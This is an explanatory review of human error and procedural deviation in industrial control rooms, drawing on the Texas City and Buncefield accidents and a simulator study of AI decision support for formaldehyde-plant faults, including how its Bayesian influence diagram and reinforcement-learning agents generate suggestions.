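# Operator errors and procedural deviations when AI suggestions support control-room decisions

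## What control-room operators do, and how they err

Refineries, chemical works and power stations run mostly under automatic control. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, controllers adjust valves and pumps to keep these near their targets, and a small crew monitors the plant on screens in a control room. The crew's hardest work begins when something leaves its normal range. An operator then has to find the problem and correct it, often within minutes, using alarms, displays and written procedures. Operators sometimes make errors in doing this. They also sometimes deviate from the procedure, which is not necessarily an error.

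A decision support system is software that diagnoses a plant fault and recommends actions but does not carry them out. If it uses artificial intelligence, the operator sees an AI suggestion, which is a short instruction for the situation at hand that the operator may follow or ignore. Vendors such as AspenTech already sell AI advisers, but it is hard to establish how many real control rooms have them. In *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, a trade report in Chemical Processing, an engineer at Dow described mixed results from trying AspenTech's adviser on a couple of applications. Dow had not released it to its operators because the cost outweighed the value. Most of what researchers know about how operators use AI suggestions therefore comes from simulators, including an experiment in which 92 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant.

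### One alarm, from start to finish

An operator's work has five stages: noticing the alarm, diagnosing the cause, choosing an action, carrying it out and checking the result. A simple fault that Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) built into the formaldehyde simulator, described in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, can illustrate these stages. A pump draws liquid methanol from a tank to feed the plant, while nitrogen flows into the tank to keep the pressure up. When the automatic pressure control fails, the nitrogen stops but the pump keeps drawing, so the pressure falls.

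When the pressure crosses a set limit, an alarm sounds and a new line appears in a list on the screen. The operator silences the sound and acknowledges the alarm by clicking to confirm having seen it. Many plants also mark alarms by urgency, which engineers call alarm prioritisation. In the simulator, red, orange and yellow stood for high, medium and low urgency. The colours hardly matter when there is only one alarm, but one fault can set off many. In an alarm flood, when more alarms arrive in a short time than a person can deal with, the operator needs a way to pick out the most important one.

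The alarm indicates low pressure but not its cause. Either the pressure control or the nitrogen supply may have failed. To find out, the operator opens a mimic, a screen that shows one section of the plant and has the controls for it, and checks the readings and how they have changed over the last few minutes.

Operators use a procedure to choose an action. In the simulated plant, each alarm had its own procedure, with steps for troubleshooting (what to look at), control (what to change) and evaluation (how to tell whether the change worked). Some operators had to find the right page in a booklet, while others clicked on the plant section and then on the alarm. For the methanol tank, the remedy is to switch the pressure control from automatic to manual and let in nitrogen by hand. The operator then has to wait for the pressure to recover, and go back to the diagnosis if it doesn't.

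In practice, people repeat these stages more often than they go through them once in order. *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries* (Balaji, Shahab and colleagues, 2023) describes a computer model of an operator, built from 48 if-then rules, that runs a simulated reactor and distillation column. After an alarm, the model finds the variable concerned, opens its trend, compares the value with the normal range and searches its memory for a similar disturbance. If it finds one, it reuses the old remedy; if not, it tries a valve. In both cases it first moves the valve slightly, then waits and checks the effect. Success makes it more likely to repeat the action. The model's gaze patterns resembled those of ten people who worked through 110 comparable tasks, which is decent evidence of where operators look and in what order, though weaker evidence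 of what they think.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

*Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* classifies 41 of 55 chemical accidents in South Korea between 2010 and 2017 as related to human failure. Such figures are common but not very informative. The process safety expert Trevor Kletz, quoted in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), compared blaming accidents on human failing to blaming falls on gravity, which is true but does not help prevent them. Knowing at what point a person's plan or action went wrong is more useful, and most people in the field use the psychologist James Reason's scheme to identify it.

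In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason sorts errors by what the person intended. If the plan was sound but the action did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. An operator who means to open the nitrogen valve but clicks on the control beside it has made a slip. An operator who switches the tank to manual, turns to another alarm and forgets to come back has had a lapse. Interruptions are a well-known cause, because people return to a task believing they had got further than they had. Reason expects omissions to be the most common type of error.

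An error is a mistake if the action went as planned but the plan was inadequate. Rule-based mistakes happen in situations that look familiar, when a person misapplies a normally good rule, applies a bad one, or fails to apply a good one. For example, an operator who has seen the tank's pressure control fail several times might open the nitrogen valve by hand again, when this time the nitrogen supply has failed. Knowledge-based mistakes happen when the situation is new and the person has no rule that applies. An operator facing a combination of faults that no procedure covers might reason that a faster pump will raise the pressure in the tank, when it actually draws the methanol out sooner and the pressure falls further.

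Reason finds one pattern under nearly all of these errors. When attention, memory or knowledge falls short, people fall back on the response that has been frequent and familiar in that setting, which usually works. He also warns against judging an error by its consequences. He considers switching on the kettle instead of the toaster the same sort of error as operating a control wrongly in a nuclear power station, as an operator did at Chernobyl in 1986.

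Reason treats violations separately in his chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008). He defines them as departures from safety rules that are usually deliberate but not malevolent, meaning that the person intends the breach but not the harm. For example, an operator commits a violation if they know that the procedure ends with an evaluation but skip it because the pressure has always come back before.

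Some violations are corner-cutting. Reason calls others necessary, because nobody could do the job without them. He explains that after each accident somebody amends the rules to forbid whatever contributed to it, so over the years the range of permitted actions shrinks while the range the job requires stays the same. British Rail, for example, forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But some couplings were too short to join except when the buffers met and compressed, so the shunters stood there anyway, and some of them died every year.

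### Procedures as written and work as done

A procedural deviation is any departure from the prescribed steps, whether or not it is deliberate or harmful. Deviations are judged against the written procedure, while errors are judged against what the person was trying to do. Slips and lapses often produce deviations, but an operator who misjudges the fault and then follows the wrong procedure exactly has made an error without deviating from that procedure. Departing from a procedure can be right when the procedure is out of date, too vague, or written for some other case.

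One of Reason's examples is the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The emergency procedure sent everyone to the accommodation area near the top, which lay in the path of the later fireball, and most of those who obeyed died. The survivors included divers who ignored the instruction, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat. Reason calls following the procedure in this case mistaken compliance, and the divers' decision to ignore it a correct violation. The two are easy to tell apart here in hindsight, but this is much harder to do while watching an operator at work, and a count of deviations alone is a poor measure of how badly a person performed.

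Deviations from procedure are also common. Reason reports a 1990s survey of 4,000 people at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England. Eighty per cent used procedures for safety-critical or quality-critical jobs, but only 30 per cent did so when solving problems. Just over half had the procedure open while they worked. Fifty-six per cent of operators and 51 per cent of managers used "black books", private notes on how to do the job that workers passed on to newcomers. Some said the job would never get done if they followed the official procedure exactly. Others trusted their own skill, assumed they knew what the procedure contained, or did not know it existed. The survey is old and covers one site, but the gap it found between written procedures and actual work also appears in accident investigations.

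### Texas City and Buncefield

On 23 March 2005, a crew at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 170-foot distillation tower. For three hours they pumped liquid in and let almost none out. The tower overflowed, liquid shot from a vent stack, the vapour caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

The startup procedure required operators to fill the bottom of the tower to a reading of 50 per cent and leave the outlet valve on automatic. The night crew filled it to 99 per cent. The day operator then kept the outlet valve shut, partly because he had understood from a colleague that the product was not to go to storage. Operators normally overfilled the tower and controlled the valve manually. The level tended to swing wildly during startups, and the furnace could be damaged if it dropped too far, so they kept it high. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board established from computer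 records that the liquid had risen beyond the range of the gauge in 15 of 19 startups over five years. Managers had investigated none of the earlier cases but had certified the procedure as up to date every year.

BP argued afterwards, probably correctly, that following the procedure would have prevented the disaster, but this does not explain why nobody followed it. The operators were guarding against a low level, a danger they knew and one the procedure did not help them with. They had a good reason to deviate, but it was still the wrong thing to do because a high level was also dangerous, which they did not know.

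Misleading instruments made the problem worse. The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, and its reading fell as the liquid rose far above that span. At 1:04 p.m. the screen showed 78 per cent, or about 8 feet of liquid, when the true level was 158 feet. One high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., but operators expected it at every startup. A backup alarm should also have sounded but never did. The day operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. This is close to automation bias, the habit of following automated advice, or relying on the absence of a warning, without enough checking. The flow into the unit appeared on one screen and the flow out on another, so the imbalance was easy to miss. When the rising liquid squeezed the remaining gas and the pressure jumped, the crew blamed overheating, the usual cause in earlier startups,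 and opened a vent. This looks like what Reason calls a rule-based mistake, in which people apply a familiar remedy to a different fault.

Nine months later, at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, a tank's level gauge stuck while the tank was being filled with petrol. *Buncefield*, by the British regulators in the COMAH Competent Authority, describes what followed. Three alarms depended on the gauge, so none could sound. An independent switch should have stopped the filling, but its installers had not understood that it needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people.

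Investigators found that the critical alarms at Buncefield never went off, although Amazu and colleagues say overlapping mimics hid them. Overlapping windows did contribute to the confusion that night over which pipeline was filling which tank. Supervisors could view only one tank fully at a time, and the display for the tank that overflowed was at or near the back of a stack. The screen also had a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected.

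The depot had hardly any procedures to deviate from. The written instructions gave no guidance on which tank to fill or whether anyone could ever fill one past its high-level alarm, and the eight supervisors each used the alarms differently. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors had started using a small alarm clock, sometimes as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full.

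### Situation awareness and workload

Neither crew had situation awareness, which means knowing what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. Researchers commonly follow Mica Endsley in dividing it into perception, understanding and projection. The Texas City operator perceived a falling level because the screen showed one, understood it as the normal effect of heating, and projected a routine startup. The understanding and projection were reasonable given the reading, but the reading was false. At Buncefield, the flow in one pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion without the supervisors' knowledge. Even with a working gauge, this would have made any estimate of when the tank would be full unreliable.

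Workload is the demand that a task makes on a person. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. The standard one, NASA-TLX, covers mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. At Texas City, one operator ran three process units, which BP estimated took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal operation, and he also had a startup to manage. He was on his 29th consecutive day of 12-hour shifts and was sleeping five or six hours a night. The Board judged that fatigue probably contributed, and saw a sign of it when the crew kept trying to lower the pressure without asking why it kept rising.

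High workload can damage situation awareness by leaving the operator no time to look around. Very low workload is also a risk, because an operator who only watches the automation may have lost track of the plant's state by the time they have to intervene. An AI suggestion could plausibly help or harm situation awareness. It might save the operator from searching through a booklet during an alarm flood, but it might also replace the looking and reasoning that would have shown them what was wrong.

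## An experiment with four kinds of operator support

The formaldehyde experiment tested whether people handle plant faults better when they have more support. Researchers from the Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and two partner organisations ran it, adding one kind of support at a time. They published a series of papers about it, which do not always use the same names or include the same participants.

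### The simulated plant

*Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulated plant, which makes about 10,000 kilograms an hour of a 30 per cent formaldehyde solution by partly oxidising methanol with air. Its six sections are the tank, methanol, compressor, heat recovery, reactor and absorber. Liquid methanol leaves the tank, turns to gas and mixes with compressed gas. A heat exchanger warms the mixture to around 200 °C before it enters the reactor. Other exchangers cool the product to around 67 °C, and water in the absorber then takes up the formaldehyde.

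The simulator has 80 alarms, including nuisance alarms that the researchers deliberately added and that are irrelevant to the fault. Each participant worked alone at three screens. The left screen showed whichever mimic the participant had opened, and the middle one showed an overview of the plant. The right screen was the support display, which held the alarm list and differed between the groups.

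### Four groups

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper booklet | No |
| 2 | Red, orange and yellow | Paper booklet | No |
| 3 | Red, orange and yellow | On screen | No |
| 4 | Red, orange and yellow | On screen | Yes |

Each group had one more feature than the group before it. Comparing Groups 1 and 2 isolates the effect of alarm prioritisation, comparing Groups 2 and 3 isolates the effect of moving from paper to screen, and comparing Groups 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the AI suggestions. If Group 4 does better than Group 1, any of the three changes could be responsible.

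The feature that Group 2 gained, which the papers usually call "alarm rationalisation", only coloured the alarms in the displays that Amazu and colleagues describe. Group 2 could see which alarms were urgent, but their list was no shorter, because all four groups had the same kind of alarm list. Some of the papers nevertheless describe the feature as filtering out non-critical alarms.

Group 4 still had the on-screen procedures, and its members could follow the AI suggestion, the procedure or both. The experiment therefore tested AI suggestions only as an addition to procedures. The suggestions came from a dynamic influence diagram, a probabilistic model of the plant.

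Two of the papers cover only Groups 3 and 4, and both rename them. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) calls Group 3 "G1" and Group 4 "G2". Anyone who reads "G2" as Group 2 will mistake a result about AI suggestions for one about coloured alarms. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) uses the clearer names "GroupN" (no AI) and "GroupAI".

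### The participants and the session

Ninety-two people took part, 36 women and 56 men, aged 21 to 61 with a mean age of 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, and the others included doctoral candidates and some professors. The papers often call them "junior process engineers", but Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that the students had no real experience as control-room operators.

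The 92 participants were split into four groups of 23, but most of the analyses use fewer people, largely because different instruments are missing data from different people. For the questionnaires, Amazu and colleagues dropped two people per group who had left too many answers blank, which left 21 in each. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analyses the simulator logs of 87 people, with 22, 23, 21 and 21 in Groups 1 to 4.

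The counts for Groups 3 and 4 are harder to reconcile. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report 48 participants, 23 without AI and 25 with it, although the design called for 23 in each group. They use 21 per group to compare performance, and only 14 and 17 for the smartwatch data. Abbas and colleagues give a total of 47 but list groups of 23 and 25, which add up to 48. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, a later analysis of heart rate and other bodily signals by Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, has 41 participants. Because of these small differences, two papers can report slightly different figures for the same group without either having miscalculated.

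*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes sessions of about two hours. In the first hour, participants trained by reading a two-page briefing, watching a five-minute video and then spending 30 to 45 minutes learning how the plant behaved and how to use their group's form of procedure. The researchers told them to deal only with critical alarms. In the second hour, participants wore a smartwatch and eye-tracking glasses while they worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each, and they filled in questionnaires after each scenario.

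Everyone did the scenarios in the same order, from easiest to hardest. Groups can still be compared within a scenario, but comparing scenarios with each other is a problem because people were also more practised and probably more tired by the time they reached the hardest one.

### Three faults

Scenario 1 repeats the earlier example, in which the methanol tank's pressure control fails. The fault begins one minute into the scenario and stops the nitrogen, which normally flows in at about 4 cubic metres an hour. The operator should switch to manual and set the flow to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. If nobody acts, the pressure keeps falling and air gets into the tank, where it can form a flammable mixture with the methanol vapour. If the pressure falls further, the plant shuts down, and if the protective systems fail too, the tank implodes.

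The time limit differs between papers. Amazu and colleagues asked participants to keep a pressure switch called PSL01 from activating within seven minutes of the first alarm. Other papers from the project assign this switch to Scenario 3, with a limit of 18 minutes. Labels ending in 01 generally belong to the tank section, so the seven-minute version for Scenario 1 is probably right.

In Scenario 2 the nitrogen supply itself fails. The first signs and the consequences of doing nothing are the same as in Scenario 1, but opening the valve by hand no longer helps. The operator has to notice that the flow isn't responding and switch to a backup supply, which takes two minutes to start. In the meantime the operator should slow the pump so that the pressure drops more slowly, and return it to automatic once the pressure is back to normal. Participants had dealt with Scenario 1 only a few minutes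 earlier, which made a rule-based mistake more likely.

Scenario 3 takes place in a different part of the plant and is the only one with an alarm flood. The temperature control between the heat recovery section and the absorber fails. The operator's first step is to switch the cooling water to manual and adjust the flow, but the manual control has failed as well. The operator cannot repair it from the control room.

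The operator therefore has to call the supervisor, who explains that a field operator must fix the fault on site and says to concentrate on the reactor alarm. The operator must then keep the reactor from overheating by adjusting the temperature of its cooling water. The scenario ends at 18 minutes, by which time the field operator has supposedly finished the repair. If the operator does nothing, the reactor overheats, which the researchers defined as reaching 400 °C. Even if the operator does everything right, the original fault remains and other alarms go off throughout the scenario.

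### What the logs measure

The simulator logged the state of the plant and participants' actions on the screens. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu and colleagues derive their main measures from these logs.

| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | From the fault to switching the nitrogen valve to manual | As in Scenario 1 | Time to switch the cooling water to manual |
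| Response time | From the fault to the last adjustment of the nitrogen flow | From the fault to switching to the backup supply | Survival time: the last action before the temperature spikes, up to 1,080 seconds |
| Recovery time | From the fault until the low-pressure alarm clears | As in Scenario 1 | Not used |
| Accuracy | Distance of the nitrogen flow from the value in the procedure | Distance of the pump power from the value in the procedure | Distance of the cooling-system temperature from the value in the procedure |

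A shorter response time is better in Scenarios 1 and 2, but a longer one is better in Scenario 3, because it means the operator kept the reactor under control for longer. In Scenario 1, response time runs until the last adjustment, so an operator who sets roughly the right flow at once and then fine-tunes it for several minutes gets a long response time.

In the first two scenarios, timing also starts at the fault, not at the alarm. The AI could point out a fault to Group 4 before any alarm sounded, so if Group 4 is faster, it could be because the advice was good, because it came early, or both. No group received an equally early warning without the advice.

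Accuracy is the squared difference between the participant's setting and the middle of the range in the procedure, so lower is better. If a procedure allows a flow of 4 to 7, a participant who chooses 4 has followed it but scores worse than one who chooses 5.5. Amazu and colleagues replaced six missing accuracy values with zero, which is a perfect score on this scale. Abbas and colleagues measured how far each setting was from the AI's suggested value, but only for Group 4.

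Participants also receive an overall grade for each scenario. In Scenarios 1 and 2, the fastest quarter of recovery times count as "optimal", the next quarter as "good" and the rest as "poor". About half of the participants will therefore always be graded "poor", even if all of them saved the tank comfortably. Scenario 3 uses fixed limits instead, and "optimal" requires at least 900 seconds and a safe outcome.

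A separate ranking scores outcomes from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). For the tank, 1 is a safe state, 2 is traces of air in the tank, 3 is air in the tank, 4 is a shutdown and 5 is an implosion. In Scenario 3, an overheated reactor is a 5. Pressing the emergency shutdown button scores a 4 whatever the reason, so an operator who stops the plant as a precaution gets a worse score than one who lets air into the methanol tank.

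In the log study, the error rate is the share of participants who ended a scenario in failure. In Scenario 3, failure means that the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm. For Scenarios 1 and 2, the printed definition of an error is that the pressure is normal or rising at the end and the plant has not shut down. This describes a success, so the opposite was presumably meant. Someone who opens the wrong procedure, realises it and saves the tank has made a slip that does not count towards the error rate.

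The logs also include counts of the alarms that went off, the alarms that participants silenced or acknowledged, and the mimics they opened. Counts of procedures opened exist only for Groups 3 and 4, because the simulator could not detect when someone opened a paper booklet. Most of the evidence on slips, lapses and procedural deviations therefore comes from the researchers' observations of the sessions.

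### Workload and situation awareness

After each scenario, participants completed the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, rating each of its six items from 1 to 7. They also completed the situation awareness rating technique (SART), in which people judge their own awareness. SART has ten items in three sets: the demands of the situation (D), the attention the person could supply (S) and their understanding (U). Amazu and colleagues combine them as

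SART = U − (D − S)

so the score goes up with understanding and goes down when the demands exceed the attention available. The weakness of SART is that people may not know what they have missed. The Texas City operator, who had a false reading in front of him, might well have given himself a good score.

The second measure, the situation present assessment method (SPAM), tests awareness more directly. While the simulator kept running, a researcher asked the participant three questions, usually around minutes 6, 8 and 12. One was about which alarm to check first, another was about why an alarm had gone off and what the participant intended to do, and the third was about what the participant's action would change. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5.

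Some participants found these questions intrusive, particularly when they were short of time or facing many alarms. In *Lessons Learnt*, Amazu and colleagues still consider SPAM more informative than SART. This is reasonable because SPAM requires people to explain the plant rather than just rate themselves.

However, the procedure differed between groups. Group 4 received suggestions early, so its first question could come as soon as minute 2, when participants had had less time to look around. Some of its questions were also different, asking what the AI suggestion was about and whether it was clear. These differences could partly explain a gap in SPAM scores between Groups 3 and 4. The researchers must also have known which group they were scoring.

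### Limits of the design

The participants were novices with less than an hour of training, which could bias the results in either direction. Novices have more to gain from advice than experienced operators, who may already know the remedy. Novices are also less equipped to judge whether the advice is good, and they have no habits from years of working with the old system.

Participants also worked alone. In a real control room, a colleague might notice a missed step or question a diagnosis, but here the only conversation in the task was the call to the supervisor in Scenario 3. They also knew that something would go wrong within minutes, whereas real operators may watch a stable plant for hours first. The experiment covered only one plant and three faults, two of them in the same tank.

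Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's advice as correct, which is the experiment's most important limitation for judging AI support. They describe the suggested control values as "ideally optimal" for the experiment and use a participant's distance from them as a measure of performance. In no condition did the AI deliberately give wrong advice, so the experiment can show whether people benefit from good suggestions but not whether they would notice a bad one.

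## How the AI suggestions are produced and shown

Group 4's suggestions came from two kinds of model. A dynamic influence diagram diagnosed the fault, predicted what the plant would do next and chose an action. If the action needed a number, such as a flow rate, a reinforcement-learning agent proposed the value. Neither is a language model. Engineers built the diagram by hand, mostly from the physics of the plant, while the agents learned by trial and error in the simulator.

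*Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2023) first described the system, and *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz and colleagues) describes it more fully. Two of the researchers worked for Hugin Expert, whose software runs the diagram. The team published the models and the code, but not the simulator.

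The system repeats the same cycle for as long as the plant runs:

1. It takes in readings from the plant and the positions of the controls.
2. It tests whether these fit together and, if they don't, looks for a fault that would explain why.
3. It predicts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps.
4. It ranks the possible actions and picks the best.
5. If the best action is a range of settings, an agent proposes an exact value, which the operator sees only if it lies inside the range.
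6. It displays a shortened procedure.

If it finds no fault, it recommends monitoring the plant. It never moves a valve itself.

### Detecting a fault

The system uses a Bayesian network to compare several readings with each other, whereas an ordinary alarm compares one reading with one limit. Each node in the network represents a variable, such as the nitrogen flow, and each arrow represents the influence of one variable on another. Every node has a table with the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the entries that match a combination of readings, one from each table, gives the probability of that combination.

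When the tank's pressure control is working in automatic mode, nitrogen flows in at 3.9 to 4 cubic metres an hour. A switch set to automatic and a flow near zero therefore don't fit together. The system measures the misfit with a formula for conflict:

conf(e) = log [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e) ]

The numerator is the probability that the readings e₁ to eₙ would occur together if they were independent. The denominator is the probability that the network assigns to the combination. The logarithm is zero if the two are equal, negative if the readings usually occur together, and positive if they rarely do. The system flags a conflict whenever the result is above zero.

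Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that the control is on automatic 95 per cent of the time and that the flow is low 5 per cent of the time, nearly always because somebody has set it low by hand. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide with a probability of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The network gives the combination a probability of only 0.002. With natural logarithms,

conf = ln (0.0475 / 0.002) = ln 23.75 ≈ 3.2

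so there is a conflict. The system then adds a possible fault to the evidence and calculates again. Suppose that a failed control has a probability of 0.01 before anyone looks at the readings. Three unrelated events would coincide with a probability of 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000475. But a failed control is exactly what produces a low flow in automatic mode, so the network gives all three together a much higher probability, 0.0019. Now

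conf = ln (0.000475 / 0.0019) = ln 0.25 ≈ −1.4

and the conflict has gone. The system reports the failed control as the fault. The same numbers can be read as an ordinary diagnosis. Automatic mode and low flow occur together with a probability of 0.002, and in 0.0019 of that the control has failed. The readings have therefore raised the probability of a failed control from 1 per cent to 95 per cent.

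This test can warn the operator before a pressure alarm does, because the flow no longer matches the switch position as soon as the flow drops, whereas the pressure takes time to reach its alarm limit. The test also gives the operator a cause, which an alarm does not.

However, it only works for readings and faults that the engineers have put into the network. For the tank, the faults were a failed control and a failed nitrogen supply. The gauge at Buncefield stuck while petrol was still flowing into a tank there, and a network that linked inflow to level could have flagged this as a conflict. To identify the cause, it would also have needed a stuck gauge on its list of faults.

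### Predicting the next ten minutes

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and for the value of each outcome. In the tank diagram, the decisions are whether to run the controls on automatic, what nitrogen flow and pump power to set, and whether to use the primary or the backup nitrogen supply. The main bad outcomes are an explosion and an implosion of the tank. Each has a cost, which Mietkiewicz and colleagues put at about 1 million US dollars for an explosion.

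The probability of each accident depends on the pressure. In the diagram, the risk of an explosion is zero between 101,200 and 102,600 pascals, which is close to normal atmospheric pressure. The paper describes an explosion as inevitable below 96,800 pascals. "Explosion" is presumably a mistake for "implosion", because the same passage links explosions to high pressure and implosions to low pressure.

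The gas law shows how quickly the tank can get from one figure to the other. The diagram calculates the pressure as

P = (M × 8.314 × 1000 × 298) / (28 × V)

where M is the mass of nitrogen in kilograms and V is the volume of gas above the liquid in cubic metres. The temperature is 298 kelvin, or 25 °C, and 28 is the molar mass of nitrogen. (The paper labels them as degrees Celsius and the molar mass of methanol, but the numbers themselves are right.) When the nitrogen stops, M stays the same, but the pump keeps lowering the liquid and so V grows. If V grows by 5 per cent, the pressure falls from 101,300 to about 96,500 pascals, which is already below the lower threshold.

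The diagram is dynamic because it contains a copy of the model for each of the next ten minutes. It starts from the measured pressure, works out the mass of nitrogen and the volume of gas one minute later, and calculates the new pressure from these. Each prediction is then the starting point for the next minute.

The forecast also assumes that the operator's future decisions will be correct. This is a reasonable way to find the best course of action, but a real operator may be slow or do something else. An action that works only if the next one follows promptly could look safer in the forecast than it is. The system does recalculate from fresh readings, so it can adjust its advice once the operator has fallen behind.

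### The cost of working in intervals

The diagram uses intervals rather than exact values for each variable, so a nitrogen flow of 5.2 might appear as "4 to 7". Mietkiewicz and colleagues filled in the table for pressure by taking 25 values from each interval of nitrogen mass and gas volume and putting them through the equation. The share of results that fell in each pressure interval became that interval's probability.

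These probabilities therefore mostly reflect how coarse the intervals are, and they don't come from records of how often a real tank reached a given pressure. Where no physical equation applied, as with the probability of a fault, the team relied on logic or prior estimates. The team says that these tables need careful revision and that plant data could improve them.

Narrower intervals would make the predictions more precise, but the tables would grow very fast. If pressure depends on two variables and all three have 10 intervals, the table has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 entries. With 20 intervals each, it has 8,000. If pressure depended directly on five variables, the table would have 1 million entries with 10 intervals each and 64 million with 20. The diagram therefore uses nitrogen mass and gas volume as intermediate steps instead of connecting every variable directly to the pressure. Even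 so, predicting ten steps ahead adds a lot of computation, and a system that advises people during an emergency has to calculate quickly.

### Ranking the actions

To choose between actions, the system calculates the expected utility of each:

EU(a) = Σₕ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here a is an action, h is a possible outcome and e is the evidence. U is the value of the outcome, which is negative for an accident, and P is the probability of the outcome given the evidence. The sum runs over all outcomes. The evidence has to include the action being considered, because the action changes how likely an accident is.

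Suppose, for example, that losing the tank costs 1 million dollars and that a safe tank costs nothing. The probabilities are invented. If the operator leaves the failed control on automatic, the chance of losing the tank is 40 per cent, so the expected utility is −400,000. Switching to manual with a flow of 0 to 1.5 cubic metres an hour reduces the chance to 25 per cent and gives −250,000. Switching to manual with a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour reduces it to 0.1 per cent and gives −1,000. The last option has the highest expected utility, so the system recommends it.

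The system does this for every decision in the diagram but lists only those where the best choice differs from the normal setting. For example, if the pump should stay on automatic, the system leaves it off the list.

The 2023 version also had a rule for several simultaneous anomalies: show the procedure with the highest expected utility. In an alarm flood, this would tell the operator what to do first, which a list of coloured alarms doesn't always do. But the ranking depends on the values assigned to outcomes, and it leaves out any outcome that hasn't been assigned a value, even a severe one.

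### From a range to an exact value

A range such as 4 to 7 leaves the operator to pick a number. To narrow the range, the system uses a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that has learned by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. The team trained separate agents for different faults, and the diagram's diagnosis determines which one runs. Each agent could learn to handle one kind of problem with less training data than it would need for the whole plant.

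An agent's input consists of the latest readings and control actions together with those from the step before. Its output is a single setting. The score, or reward, is

r = −Σᵢ |yᵢ − target for yᵢ|

where the yᵢ are the readings. If tank pressure were the only reading, being 1,000 pascals away from the target would score −1,000 and being 200 away would score −200. The agent learns to choose settings that lead to the highest total score over time, with later scores counting for less.

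The training method, TD3, uses one neural network to choose the setting and two others to estimate the total score that will follow. Methods of this kind tend to overestimate this score, so TD3 trains on the lower of the two estimates. It also updates the choosing network less often than the estimating networks, which makes learning more stable.

The agent and the diagram have different aims. The agent is scored only on how close the readings are to their targets, not on accident costs. The agent is also a neural network, so its proposals are much harder to explain than the diagram's recommendations. Mietkiewicz and colleagues therefore let the diagram overrule the agent. If the diagram recommends 4 to 7 and the agent proposes 5.6, the operator sees 5.6. If the agent proposes 8, the operator sees only the diagram's range.

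This check keeps out extreme values, but it can't catch a wrong diagnosis, because the range comes from the same diagram as the diagnosis. Abbas and colleagues call the range a "confidence interval", but it is a recommended band of settings and doesn't measure uncertainty.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of their paper, shows two of the trained agents controlling the simulator directly. One adjusts the nitrogen valve to bring the tank pressure back to normal. The other controls the temperature of the reactor's cooling system, and its settings rise and fall in a wave, changing constantly and abruptly.

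Abbas and colleagues attribute the swings to the demands of the alarm-flood scenario. The reward may also contribute, because it penalises distance from the target but not frequent adjustment, so training does little to make the agent's adjustments smooth. A computer can easily follow such a pattern, but a person with a screen full of other alarms can't. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the best way back to normal operation is to follow the agents precisely or let them act alone. Their evidence comes from faults that the agents were trained to handle, so the conclusion may not hold for other faults.

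### The advice in each scenario

In Scenario 1, the tank's pressure control fails. The control is on automatic but the nitrogen flow is too low, and a failed control explains this conflict. With this fault entered in the diagram, the option with the highest utility is to switch to manual and set the flow to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The agent proposes 5.6, within that range. The operator then sees the fault, the instruction to switch to manual and the exact setting.

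In Scenario 2, where the nitrogen supply fails, the system first misdiagnoses the problem as a failed control. The readings look the same as in Scenario 1, and the system gives this diagnosis even though the network can't yet distinguish the two failures. About ten seconds later it checks the readings again and finds that the flow still doesn't match the setting. A failed control no longer explains this, but a failed supply does, so the system now advises switching to the backup. Mietkiewicz and colleagues don't make clear whether this second check works only if the operator has already tried manual control.

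Starting with the control is defensible. Switching to manual takes little time, and if the flow doesn't respond, the operator knows the problem is elsewhere. But the system presents one fault as the answer when two are still possible. A Bayesian network can assign a probability to each, and seeing both would give the operator some warning that the advice might change.

The advice continues to change after that. While the backup starts up, the diagram assumes a nitrogen flow of only 0 to 1.5 cubic metres an hour. The system therefore recommends reducing the pump power to an exact value proposed by an agent, and later returning the pump to automatic. An operator who read the box once and then looked away would miss part of the remedy.

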